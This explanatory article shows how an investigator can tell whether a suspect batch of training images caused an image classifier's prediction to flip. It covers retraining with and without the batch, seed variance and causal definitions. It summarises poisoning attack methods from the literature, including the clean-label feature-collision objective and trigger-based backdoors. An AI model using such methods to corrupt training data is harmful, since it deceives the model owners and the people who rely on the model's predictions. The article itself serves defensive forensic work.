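# How to tell whether poisoned training data caused a particular model prediction to change

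## How poisoned training data changes a prediction

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training data, or alters existing ones, to change how the trained model behaves. Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. Others want to change its prediction for a single input. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who corrupts a lender's training data so that the model approves the loan. The added or altered examples are the poison, and the input whose prediction changes is the target.

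An investigator starts from the changed prediction. A model that used to label some input correctly now gets it wrong, somebody notices a batch of odd training examples, and the two facts look connected. Such a batch is a suspect set, which may or may not be poison. Saying that it caused the change means, roughly, that the output would have been different if the training data had been different. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the influence of a training example in a way close to this.

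### How a classifier learns

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. If it is a neural network, its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. For a given photo, the network computes a score for every class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability it assigns to a label is its confidence in that label.

Changes in probability are hard to compare near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.50 to 0.59 and a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 are both nine points, but the second cuts the combined probability of all other labels by a factor of ten. Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a label with probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about 4.6 for 0.99. A two-class model chooses a label when that label's log-odds are above zero. In a two-class network, the log-odds equal the label's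 score minus the other label's score, before the scores are converted to probabilities. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) compares training runs on this difference in scores, because it can vary between runs that predict the same labels.

Training sets the weights. It starts from random values and repeatedly reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the label attached to a training example. A common choice is −ln of the confidence in that label: about 0.1 if the confidence is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (this list of responses is the gradient) and then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. For one training example z, with θ standing for all the weights and η for the size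 of the step, the update is

θ_new = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. In practice each step averages over a batch of examples, and training goes through the whole data set many times.

Because every prediction uses the same weights, a step on one photo also moves the predictions for other photos. The simplest case shows by how much. Take a two-class linear model, whose log-odds for "dog" are a weighted sum of the input's features. Let x be the features of a training example, y its label (1 for "dog", 0 for "bird"), p the model's current confidence that it is a dog, and x_t the features of the target. One step on the training example changes the target's log-odds for "dog" by

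η (y − p) (x · x_t)

The term y − p is the model's error on the training example. If the label is "dog" and the model assigns "dog" a probability of 0.99, the error is 0.01 and the training step has almost no effect. If the probability is only 0.1, the error is 0.9 and the effect is ninety times as strong. The term x · x_t measures the similarity between the training example and the target. Li and colleagues derive the same structure for neural networks, though there it is an approximation for small steps and the similarity depends on the current weights. So an attacker who wants to change one prediction looks for training examples that the model represents as similar to the target and that carry a label the model would not have given them.

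### Why two runs on the same data differ

A training run involves random choices: the starting weights, the order of the data, and often small changes to the photos, such as flips and shifts. The seed is the number that fixes these choices.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) shows how much a prediction can depend on the random seed. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photos and 10,000 test photos in ten classes, and varied only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Predictions for individual photos varied far more. The networks labelled one test photo correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%, so whether a particular model gets such a photo right is largely a matter of chance.

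Slightly changing one starting weight can alter about as many predictions as changing the random seed. In longer runs, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test predictions. Two networks with the same seed, one of which had a single starting weight multiplied by 1.001, disagreed on 5.14%. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness and found that changing one weight at the start led otherwise identical runs to different solutions. The same kind of change had much less effect after even 0.5% of training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that networks also disagree on correctly classified photos, though less often than on misclassified ones.

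Jordan could repeat a run exactly by fixing all his seeds, but he found that changing only the first batch of data had about the same effect as changing one weight. Removing fifty images changes many batches, so the new run will drift away from the old one, even with the same seeds and even if the images were harmless.

### Three kinds of poisoning

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by what the attacker changes: the labels, the inputs, or both.

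The simplest attack is to mislabel some of the training photos without altering them. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* points out that this is often easier than tampering with the inputs, because label errors are already common and many labels come from outside sources. The crudest way to attack a single target is to add it to the training data with the wrong label. A model that fits its training data closely will then repeat the mistake. The weakness of mislabeling is that a person who checks the labels will see, for example, a bird marked "dog".

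Clean-label poisoning gets past that check, since every poisoned photo carries the label that a human reviewer would give it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known early form. Suppose the target t is a fish and the attacker wants the answer "dog". The attacker takes an ordinary dog photo b and searches for an altered photo x that minimises

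‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's internal description of the photo, taken from the layer just before the output. The left-hand term moves that description closer to the fish's, the right-hand term keeps the pixels close to the dog's, and β sets the balance between them. The reviewer sees a dog and labels the photo "dog". Training the network to fit this label can then make it classify the fish as "dog" too, because the two photos have similar internal descriptions.

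How well this attack works depends on how much of the network is trained. Shafahi and colleagues first froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer on 900 dogs and 900 fish plus one poisoned photo. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. They acknowledge that this setting favored the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit almost any labels. When they trained all the layers of a different network, a single poisoned photo failed in their test case because the network adjusted its early layers and learned to distinguish the poison from the target. They then used fifty poisoned photos, each with a faint overlay of the target, and the network labeled a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials.

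Backdoors work on more than one input. The attacker adds a chosen pattern, the trigger, to some training photos and usually gives them a chosen label too. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022) describes triggers that replace a patch of the image, triggers that blend into the whole image, and natural-looking triggers such as sunglasses on a face. The model learns to associate the trigger with the label, then misclassifies any photo that contains it. So the attacker must also get the trigger into the photo the model is asked to classify, which attacks on a single unaltered target do not require. In some backdoors, including several covered in *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023), the poisoned photos all have correct labels.

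### Why accuracy gives no warning

An attacker has good reason to leave other predictions alone because, as Lukas and Kerschbaum note, a model that stays accurate on clean photos attracts less scrutiny and is more likely to be used. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) gives an example in which the boundary between dogs and parrots bends just enough to put one dog photo on the parrot side, while nearly all the other photos stay on the same side as before. Large networks make this easier because, according to Zhao and colleagues, they can memorise unusual examples without losing much accuracy on ordinary ones.

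The attack is hard to detect from test accuracy. On 10,000 test photos, one flipped prediction lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Jordan found that changing the seed alone produces a standard deviation of 0.15 points, equivalent to about fifteen photos. In Shafahi and colleagues' dog-and-fish experiment, accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 points and by 0.4 at worst.

How often a small amount of poison changes a prediction depends on the targeted image, so average success rates can mislead. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. With poison making up 1% of the training data, 900 attacks on airplane photos had an average success rate of 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight trials and 17% worked in three or fewer. The researchers then cut the poison to 0.1% (50 of 50,000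 images) and targeted dog photos. The attack succeeded 66% of the time on photos that clean models had classified least reliably during training, and 26% of the time on those they had classified most reliably.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who suspects poisoning may be asking any of these:

- Does the data contain poison?
- Is the model compromised?
- Did the poison change this prediction?
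- Which examples did it?

Much work on defences deals with the data or with the model as a whole. Cinà and colleagues distinguish methods that remove harmful examples before training from methods that inspect a finished model for signs of tampering. Lukas and Kerschbaum treat detection as predicting whether a model was trained on poisoned data.

A yes on either count leaves the individual prediction unexplained. In the failed attacks of Xu and colleagues the training data did contain poison, and the target did not take the label that the attacker wanted. The opposite also happens. Before they scored their attacks, they checked 9,000 pairings of a target photo with a wrong label, and in 1,135 of them a clean model already gave that wrong label. With poison in the data, each of these would have passed for a successful attack. (The share is high partly because half of the photos were ones that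 clean models found hardest to classify.)

To explain one changed prediction, an investigator has to establish whether the poison changed it and, if so, which examples were responsible. Leaving a suspect set of fifty images out of training might restore the right label without showing whether all fifty mattered or only three. Some methods address this by tracing a prediction back to individual training examples.

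### What an investigator may hold

What anyone can find out depends on what the developer kept.

| What the investigator holds | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The training data, with the suspect set marked | Examining the suspect images; building a data set without them |
| The training code and settings | A comparison run, which leaves out or replaces the suspect set and keeps everything else the same |
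| The seed | Repeating the original run, to confirm that the code and data are the right ones; paired runs, one with the suspect set and one without, that share a seed |
| Saved checkpoints (copies of the weights from points during training) | Seeing when the prediction turned; estimating each example's influence without retraining |
| An older model | Showing that the prediction used to be different |

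The data and the code matter most, because together they let an investigator train a second model for comparison. Xu and colleagues assume a defender who has the clean data and can train a clean model on it. Reusing the seed may not reproduce the original model, partly because of the drift between runs and partly because some hardware does not give exactly the same result twice, which Kwok and colleagues list as a source of randomness. Checkpoints are useful for methods that, according to Li and colleagues, add up the interactions between an example's gradient and the target's over the course of training. An investigator with only the finished model can look for a backdoor, but has nothing to compare the prediction with.

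An older model is often the first thing to hand, and it is the easiest to read too much into.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a team maintains a model that labels photos "dog" or "bird". The team trained the current version on 50,000 images, and 50 of these (0.1%) have since come under suspicion. Nobody yet knows whether these 50 images, called the suspect set, are poisoned.

The target is a photo of a bird. The two versions of the model treat it as follows:

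| | Probability of "dog" | Log-odds of "dog" | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's model | 0.09 | −2.3 | bird |
| New model | 0.83 | 1.6 | dog |

The log-odds have risen by 3.9 and crossed zero, so the label has flipped. The fifty suspect images may not account for the whole rise, because the team also changed the seed, other training data and some of the settings between the two versions. Any of these could have changed the photo's log-odds by itself. Comparing the two models shows that the prediction changed, but not how much each of these differences contributed to the 3.9.

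## What it means to say that the poison caused the change

To find out what the fifty suspect images did, the team has to compare the new model with the one it would have got without those images, which it has never trained. By this definition, the suspect set caused the change if that model would have labelled the photo "bird", but not if it would still have chosen "dog".

Under what lawyers call the but-for test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, traces most recent definitions of the cause of a single event back to this idea, as the philosopher David Lewis developed it in 1973. Halpern distinguishes general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about single events, such as the claim that thirty years of smoking gave one particular man cancer last year. The success rates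 of poisoning attacks are general. They make it plausible that fifty poisoned images could flip a prediction, but they don't show whether a particular set of fifty flipped a particular prediction.

Statisticians define the effect of the suspect set as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the target's log-odds for "dog" when the set is in the training data and Y(0) is the log-odds when it is not. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation to study whole stages of training, and describes the basic difficulty that only one of the two outcomes ever happens. In the invented example, Y(1) is 1.6 and Y(0) is unknown. The −2.3 from last month's model can't be used as Y(0), because the two versions also differ in other ways. If Y(0) were −1.0, the fifty images would account for 2.6 of the 3.9-point rise, and those other differences for the remaining 1.3.

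### Three choices behind the definition

"Without the suspect images" can mean several things. Li and colleagues list three choices that someone has to make before the influence of a training example has a definite value:

- the behaviour B, which is what to measure: the loss, a class's score or the log-odds, for instance;
- the intervention P, which is what to do to the data: remove the example, say, or change how heavily it counts;
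- the training process T, which leads from the changed data to a changed model: training again from scratch, or adjusting the finished model by a single step.

Together the three make up a specification, S = (B, P, T). The influence of training example k on the target q is then

I_S(q, k) = E[B(q; θ_k^cf) − B(q; θ_D)]

Here θ_D denotes the weights of the model trained on the full data, θ_k^cf the weights resulting from the intervention on example k, and E an average over any randomness in training. For a suspect set, the intervention applies to all fifty images at once. If removing the images lowers the log-odds for "dog" from 1.6 to −1.0, the formula gives −2.6. The negative sign means that the images were pushing the model towards "dog".

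Li and colleagues tested how much the choices matter using logistic regression, a simple model, and FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. This model's loss has a single lowest point, so they could calculate very precisely where training would end up after a change to the data. Each run had 20,000 training examples. For each target, they ranked 1,000 of these by influence, then changed one part of the specification and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.408 means that about 70% of pairs of examples kept their order.

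| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss, and lead of the correct class's score over the next highest | 0.747 | 87% |
| Behaviour | Loss, and the correct class's score alone | 0.408 | 70% |
| Intervention | Removing an example, and counting it very slightly more | 0.980 | 99% |
| Intervention | Removing an example, and counting it much more | 0.771 | 89% |
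| Process | One training step, and five steps | 0.957 | 98% |
| Process | One training step, and the shift in the loss's lowest point | 0.043 | 52% |

Some changes had little effect on the ranking of examples, while others left almost none of the original order. In a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, the rankings from removing examples and from giving them more weight were practically unrelated, with τ between −0.05 and 0.06. This last comparison relies on a formula for very small changes in an example's weight. Two investigators can therefore both calculate correctly and still blame different images. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) draws the same lesson from earlier work, that one has to say what is being estimated before asking whether the estimate is accurate.

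Li and colleagues prove that two measures of a model's behaviour give the same ranking if one always rises when the other does. When the only classes are "dog" and "bird", confidence in "dog" and the log-odds for "dog" are related in this way, so they rank the suspects identically for any one model. The raw score for "dog" can give a different order because it does not reflect changes in the score for "bird".

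The choice between the label and the log-odds matters more. Suppose that removing the images lowered the log-odds from 1.6 to 0.2. The label would still be "dog", so the images would fail the but-for test, even though they had contributed 1.4 to the log-odds. *Causes and Explanations*, in which Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out an influential definition of cause, points out that people often want to know why something happened one way as opposed to another, such as why a forest burned in June as opposed to May. An investigator can likewise treat "why dog as opposed to bird?" and "why 1.6 as opposed to 0.2?" as separate questions and report an answer to each.

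Investigating an incident calls for retraining the model from the start without the images, using the same code and settings, because the question is what would have happened if they had never been in the training data. Taking a single training step on the finished model instead measures how that model would respond to the images now.

Rege describes a complication in systems that help collect their own training data, as in reinforcement learning. Removing an early example changes the model, and the changed model would have collected different data afterwards. An investigator can calculate the example's effect with the later data held fixed or allowed to change, and Rege constructs a case in which the two results have opposite signs. The two results are the same when the data set is fixed in advance, like the 50,000 images in the invented example.

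### Removing an image or restoring it

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang treat modifying a training input as "a different counterfactual" from removing it. This distinction matters for poisoning because attackers often alter genuine images.

Suppose a clean-label attacker alters fifty genuine dog photos, and the model's prediction for a target image changes from "bird" to "dog". Removing the photos from the training data eliminates both the alterations and fifty dog photos, whereas restoring the originals eliminates only the alterations. If the prediction returns to "bird" after removal but not after restoration, the unaltered photos would also have changed it to "dog", so the photos were a cause of the change and the tampering was not.

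For mislabelled images, the effects of removing a photo and correcting its label can be compared over one training step of the linear model described earlier. A step on a bird photo labelled "dog" raises the target's log-odds of "dog" by η(1 − p)(x · x_t), where p is the model's current confidence that the training photo shows a dog. Removing the photo cancels that rise. Correcting its label also adds a push of ηp(x · x_t) towards "bird", so the log-odds end up η(x · x_t) lower than they would with the wrong label. Correcting the label has twice the effect of removing the photo at p = 0.5, and ten times the effect at p = 0.9, when the model has largely learned the wrong label.

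Experiments with full training runs gave similar results. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, found that they could flip predictions by relabelling fewer examples than they would have had to remove. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park et al., 2022) estimates that, for about half of the CIFAR-10 test photos, removing up to 250 training images chosen for that photo would make models misclassify it. Mislabelling 35 chosen images was enough for half of the test photos.

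The right intervention depends on what the attacker did. If the attacker added new images, removing them recovers the training data as it would have been without the attack. If the attacker altered or relabelled existing images, restoring the originals does the same, provided they still exist. If they don't, the altered or relabelled images can be removed instead, but this also discards whatever the genuine photos contributed.

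### This model or the average model

Even after an investigator has settled all this, "the model without the suspect images" is still not a single model, because every seed produces a different one. One way out is to average. *Datamodels* defines the effect of removing a set of examples R from a training set S as

E[f(x; S) − f(x; S∖R)]

where f(x; S) is the model's output on the target x after training on S, S∖R is the training set without R, and E averages over training runs. This average effect is what most research on the subject measures. According to Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, the standard score for influence methods compares their predictions with the expected output of retrained models, and researchers usually train with five seeds for each subset of the data. *GUDA* (2026), which studies image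 generators, is explicit about the limits of such comparisons. Its "counterfactual" compares models trained with and without a group of examples, and makes no causal claim about an individual case.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, argue that people often want to know about one particular model instead. They split the expected squared error of any prediction f̂ about a retrained model's output f into two parts:

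E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can shrink the left-hand part, which measures how far the prediction is from the average output. The right-hand part is the variation between seeds, which no knowledge of the training data can reduce. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing every random choice in training, so that only a change in the data can change the output.

A developer deciding whether to delete the fifty images before the next training run needs the average effect, because the next run will have a new seed. Someone explaining an incident needs the effect on the deployed model, because that model mislabelled the photo. The two effects can lead to different conclusions. Suppose three runs without the suspect set gave log-odds for "dog" of −0.5, −0.5 and 4.0. The average is 1.0, which corresponds to "dog", although two of the three models chose "bird". If the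 deployed model shares its seed with one of those two, the suspect set changed its label.

Fixing the seed makes the question precise, but it also makes the but-for test too easy to pass. If the target photo is borderline, removing fifty harmless images might change its prediction because of the drift that Jordan observed. It would then be literally true that this model would have predicted "bird" but for those images, even though removing almost any other fifty might have had the same effect.

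Ilyas and Engstrom limit this problem in two ways. They give each removed example a weight of zero, which leaves its place in the batch empty and keeps the other examples in the same order. They also restrict their method to what they call smooth training, in which small changes in examples' weights have small, regular effects. They note that many standard training routines are not smooth. An investigator using one of those routines has to show that the suspect set had a larger effect than an equally large set of ordinary images would have had, which takes repeated comparison runs. Those runs can bound the probability that the suspect set changed this particular model's label, but they don't always establish whether it did.

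### Two batches that are each enough

The but-for test also has a well-known blind spot, and an attacker who plants more poison than necessary can hide in it. In a variant of the invented example, suppose that the fifty images came in two batches, A and B, and that seed variation is small enough to ignore. Training on each combination gives:

| Suspect images in the training data | Log-odds of "dog" | Label chosen |
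|---|---|---|
| Neither batch | −1.0 | bird |
| A only | 1.0 | dog |
| B only | 1.0 | dog |
| Both batches | 1.6 | dog |

Removing only batch A or only batch B leaves the label at "dog", because the other batch is still there. An investigator who tests one batch at a time will conclude that neither caused the change, even though removing both restores "bird". Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down.

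Leave-one-out is the but-for comparison applied to one item at a time. Measured in log-odds, it gives each batch 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6. The two values add up to 1.2, less than half of the 2.6 that the batches contribute together. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) calls this amplification, meaning that a group's effect substantially exceeds the sum of its members' individual effects. Its analysis of linear regression links amplification to clusters of similar examples, and a batch of poison is likely to form such a cluster. The paper also describes cancellation, in which a whole group has less effect than some part of it. This could happen with a suspect set that mixes poison with clean bird photos, because removing the clean photos would push the target back towards "dog".

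The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total effect between the batches. It adds the batches to the training data in every possible order and averages each batch's contribution. If A is added first, the log-odds rise from −1.0 to 1.0, a contribution of 2.0. If A is added second, they rise from 1.0 to 1.6, a contribution of 0.6. The average is 1.3. By symmetry, B also gets 1.3, and the two shares add up to the total effect of 2.6.

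This is a fair way to divide an effect, but the shares do not predict the result of any single removal. No change to batch A alone would change the log-odds by 1.3. The calculation also requires training a model for every combination of batches, which means four models for two batches and 1,024 for ten.

Halpern and Pearl tackled the blind spot directly. Their approach describes a situation with variables and equations, here "the model chooses 'dog' if A or B is present". For A to be a cause of "dog", three conditions have to hold:

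1. A was in the training data and the model did choose "dog".
2. The but-for test succeeds in the actual situation or in some permitted variation of it.
3. The cause contains nothing unnecessary. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the fire.

The versions of the definition differ in which variations they permit. The two earlier versions let the investigator suppose, within limits, that other things had been different. If B had been absent, A would have determined the label, so A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B. Halpern's 2015 version only allows other variables to be held at their actual values. B was present, so removing A alone would not have changed the label. The smallest change that would have produced "bird" is removing both. Under this version, A and B together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

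*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies the 2015 version to the forest fire and likewise finds that lightning and arson are one joint cause. It also calculates a degree of responsibility, which is one divided by the total number of events in the cause and other events that have to be held fixed. With two events in the cause and none held fixed, lightning and arson each have a responsibility of 1/2.

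| Approach | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, label | no effect | no effect |
| Leave-one-out, log-odds | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value, log-odds | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Halpern–Pearl, earlier versions | a cause of "dog" | a cause of "dog" |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 version | part of a joint cause of "dog" | part of a joint cause of "dog" |

Halpern sees merit in both verdicts. Calling each batch a cause matches ordinary speech, while calling each one part of a cause distinguishes this case from one in which the label flips only if both batches are present. In the latter case, removing either batch would restore "bird", so each passes the plain but-for test and is a cause under every version of the definition.

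Halpern also shows that whether something counts as a cause depends on how precisely the outcome is described. If the description of the fire includes its intensity, and two sources made the fire fiercer than one would have, then each source is a cause even under the 2015 version. Describing the prediction by its log-odds instead of its label has a similar effect. Neither batch alone explains why the model chose "dog", but each explains why the log-odds were 1.6 rather than 1.0.

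Zhang and colleagues caution that this tradition deals mostly with small problems whose outcomes can be listed, such as two people throwing rocks at a bottle, and is hard to apply to training a large model. The two-batch case is manageable because we can compare four training runs instead of tracing everything that happens inside the network. For most investigations, the useful part is the idea of a joint cause, which justifies removing the whole suspect set first and testing its parts afterwards.

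An undiscovered second batch of poison makes the cause harder to judge. If the team removes A, the only batch it suspects, and still gets "dog", A may wrongly appear to have had no effect. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), retraining without the identified manipulated data did not restore accuracy on the affected inputs unless the researchers had identified nearly all of the manipulated data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) concludes that a retrained model is not the gold standard in this situation, since unknown manipulated examples may remain in its training data. An unchanged label after removal is therefore evidence that the suspect set was not the cause only to the extent that the remaining data is clean. If removal does restore "bird", that finding holds even if undiscovered poison remains elsewhere.

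### Honest examples can pass the same test

Nothing in the counterfactual definition mentions an attacker. It applies equally to ordinary data, and ordinary predictions often depend on surprisingly few training examples.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction. Using logistic regression on five text-classification tasks, they estimated the influence of every training example and added examples to the set until the estimates implied that the label would flip. They then retrained the model without the set to check. For movie reviews, with each text represented by its word counts, they found a set for 78% of the test reviews, and removing it almost always flipped the label. These sets contained an average of 151 of the 6,920 training examples.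 For student essays, they found a set only 12% of the time.

In one case, removing a single training example would have corrected a model's mistake. The model had labelled a favourable review of a film about sex, drugs and show tunes as negative. The training example was another review, "An overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", which was correctly labelled negative and shared little with the favourable review beyond some vocabulary. It caused the mistake by the but-for test, even though nobody had planted it.

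Image classifiers are fragile in the same way. For 300 random CIFAR-10 test photos, *Datamodels* estimated how many training images one would have to remove before models misclassified each photo on average. For 20% of the photos, the estimate was fewer than 40 images, or 0.08% of the training set. Training several models without the chosen images confirmed that removing the estimated number was enough for over 90% of the photos. The suspect set in the invented example has fifty images, so its small size doesn't show that it is poison.

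These small sets come from a deliberate search, which affects how to interpret a flipped label. If the team chose the fifty images because they came from one unfamiliar account, then restoring "bird" by removing them is informative, since removing most sets of fifty images would have little effect on most photos. If the team found them by ranking all 50,000 images by their influence on the target, a flip is less informative because it is close to what the search was designed to produce.

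The smallest set of training examples whose removal flips a prediction may not be unique. Yang, Jain and Wallace warn that removing any one of several sets may flip the same prediction, and that the set a search finds may depend on the random seed. They add that the examples in such a set "may or may not be noisy or problematic", so a person has to judge them.

A method can be good at finding training examples whose removal changes a prediction and still miss the poisoned examples that caused a prediction. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) compared several methods for choosing influential training images on CIFAR-10. One existing method, TRAK, came close to the best at choosing images whose removal made models misclassify a photo. When the researchers used the same methods to find images they had planted to create a backdoor, TRAK did no better than chance,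 with a recall of 0.009 for its fifty highest-ranked images against 0.011 for random choice. According to the paper, a removal test shows that examples matter to a prediction, but not that they are the ones driving it.

Deliberately corrupted data and clean data can also jointly cause a prediction. In one experiment, Yang, Xu and Yu gave 40% of the customers in a loan data set an arbitrary tag and marked 90% of the creditworthy customers with the tag as defaulters. They then looked for the smallest set of training examples that, if relabelled, would flip the model's prediction for a misclassified customer. Corrupted records made up an average of 60% of this set for customers with the tag, compared with 23% for those without it.

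Whether the suspect set caused the change is a separate question from whether somebody planted it. Restoring the original images tests whether the alterations to them caused the change, but a faulty image converter could have made those alterations. To establish that someone meant to change the model, an investigator needs evidence from outside the model, such as upload records, earlier copies of the images, or pixel patterns that make sense only as an attack.

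## Comparing the model's output with and without the suspected data

In the invented example, the target's log-odds for "dog" are 1.6 when the training data includes the fifty suspect images. To find out what they would be without those images, the team needs to retrain the model without them. The result also varies with the random seed, so the team trains one model with the images and one without for each of several seeds.

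### The procedure

1. Freeze the code, the settings, the software versions and the type of processor, and keep an exact copy of the training data.
2. Repeat the original run, with the suspect set and the original seed. If the log-odds come out at 1.6 again, the team has the right code and data.
3. Choose whether to remove the suspect images or restore the originals, depending on what the attacker did.
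4. Pick the seeds before seeing any results, and include the deployed model's seed.
5. For each seed, train one model with the suspect set and one without it, for the same number of steps.
6. Give the target to every finished model, cropped and resized in exactly the same way, and save the scores for all classes as well as the label.
7. Within each pair, subtract the output without the suspect set from the output with it. Then look at all the differences together.

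Picking the seeds in advance stops the team from adding runs until the answer looks right. Saving the target's output at several points late in training also helps, since the output for a single photo can fluctuate from step to step. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tracks its interventions throughout fine-tuning to separate lasting effects from ones that appear only at isolated checkpoints. It also makes the same change to matched random examples, which is the idea behind placebo removal.

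Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a finished model, already uses paired runs and often takes a retrained model as the standard to match. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) starts the original and retrained models from the same weights, so that differences between them do not simply come from different random starts. It uses ten seeds on each of ten data sets. Its main experiments process the whole data set at every step, so there are no batches to keep in order. Most image models do train in batches, where a shared seed achieves less than one might expect.

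### Deleting images also reshuffles the rest

The seed sets the order of the training data by controlling how the program shuffles a list. If the team deletes the fifty images, the list has 49,950 entries instead of 50,000, and the same seed will usually shuffle it into an unrelated order. The two runs then train on different images from the first batch onwards. The random flips and shifts applied to each image also change, because the program draws them one after another, and deleting an image changes which draws the later images get.

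Removing data can also change the size of the last batch. With batches of 125 images, the full data set of 50,000 fills exactly 400 batches, but 49,950 images fill 399 and leave a last batch of 75. *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* (2022) reports spikes in the results of retrained image models exactly where the deletions had left a final batch of one image. The models used batch normalisation, which rescales each image's internal values by the average and spread of its batch, and a batch of one has no spread. Deleting a larger share of the data also shortens training if the number of passes stays fixed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, avoid this by training for the same number of steps however much data they remove.

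Giving the suspects zero weight, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, solves most of these problems, because the program still shuffles and loads the full list. The gradient at step t is then

g_t = Σ w_i ∇ℓ(z_i; θ_t)

where the sum runs over the images z_i in the batch, and w_i is 1 for an ordinary image and 0 for a suspect. If the program divides this sum by the batch size, it should go on dividing by 125 even when one of the images has zero weight. Dividing by 124 would make every other image in that batch count slightly more.

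With fifty suspected examples scattered over 400 batches, about 47 batches in each pass contain at least one. The other 353 contain the same examples in both runs.

In a network with batch normalisation, giving a suspect image zero weight doesn't fully remove its influence. The image still passes through the network and enters the batch's averages, so it can affect how the model learns from the other 124. The team can avoid this by replacing each suspect with an ordinary image, but then the comparison also includes the effects of those fifty replacements. If the suspects all arrived in a separate stage of training, a third option is to skip that stage's updates, which is the intervention Zhang and colleagues study. This also removes the effect of every harmless example in the stage.

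None of these methods prevents the drift that follows from any small change early in training. In a random order, the first of the fifty suspects appears after about 1,000 images on average, in the eighth batch. If training makes 50 passes, the first 0.5% of it covers 100 batches, which will contain about a dozen suspects. Kwok and colleagues found that tiny changes during this period make two runs diverge the most. A shared seed therefore makes the two models in a pair somewhat alike, but they will still differ in ways unrelated to the content of the suspect images.

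Pairing should work better when the team fine-tunes an existing model. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although stability varied greatly between tasks, and further pre-training of language models sometimes reduced stability. Using wider or shallower networks and increasing the step size more slowly at the start also reduced the instability but did not remove it. Ilyas and Engstrom describe a related workaround, in which the team trains for a few hundred steps and uses the result as a fixed starting point for all later runs. The comparison then misses any effect the suspected data had before that point.

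### Rounding errors on the processor

Two training runs can differ even if the data, code and seed are the same. Neural networks usually train on graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums among thousands of units working in parallel, so the order of the additions can vary between runs. That order can affect the result because a computer keeps only a fixed number of digits. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

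Besides the order of summation, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two sources of variation in deep-learning software. Some programs automatically pick whichever algorithm seems fastest at the time, and some use atomic operations, which let parallel processes add to the same number in whatever order they finish. The resulting errors are tiny, but training can amplify them. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), a change of size 10⁻⁷ early in training, roughly the rounding error for a number near 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic, produced a substantially different network.

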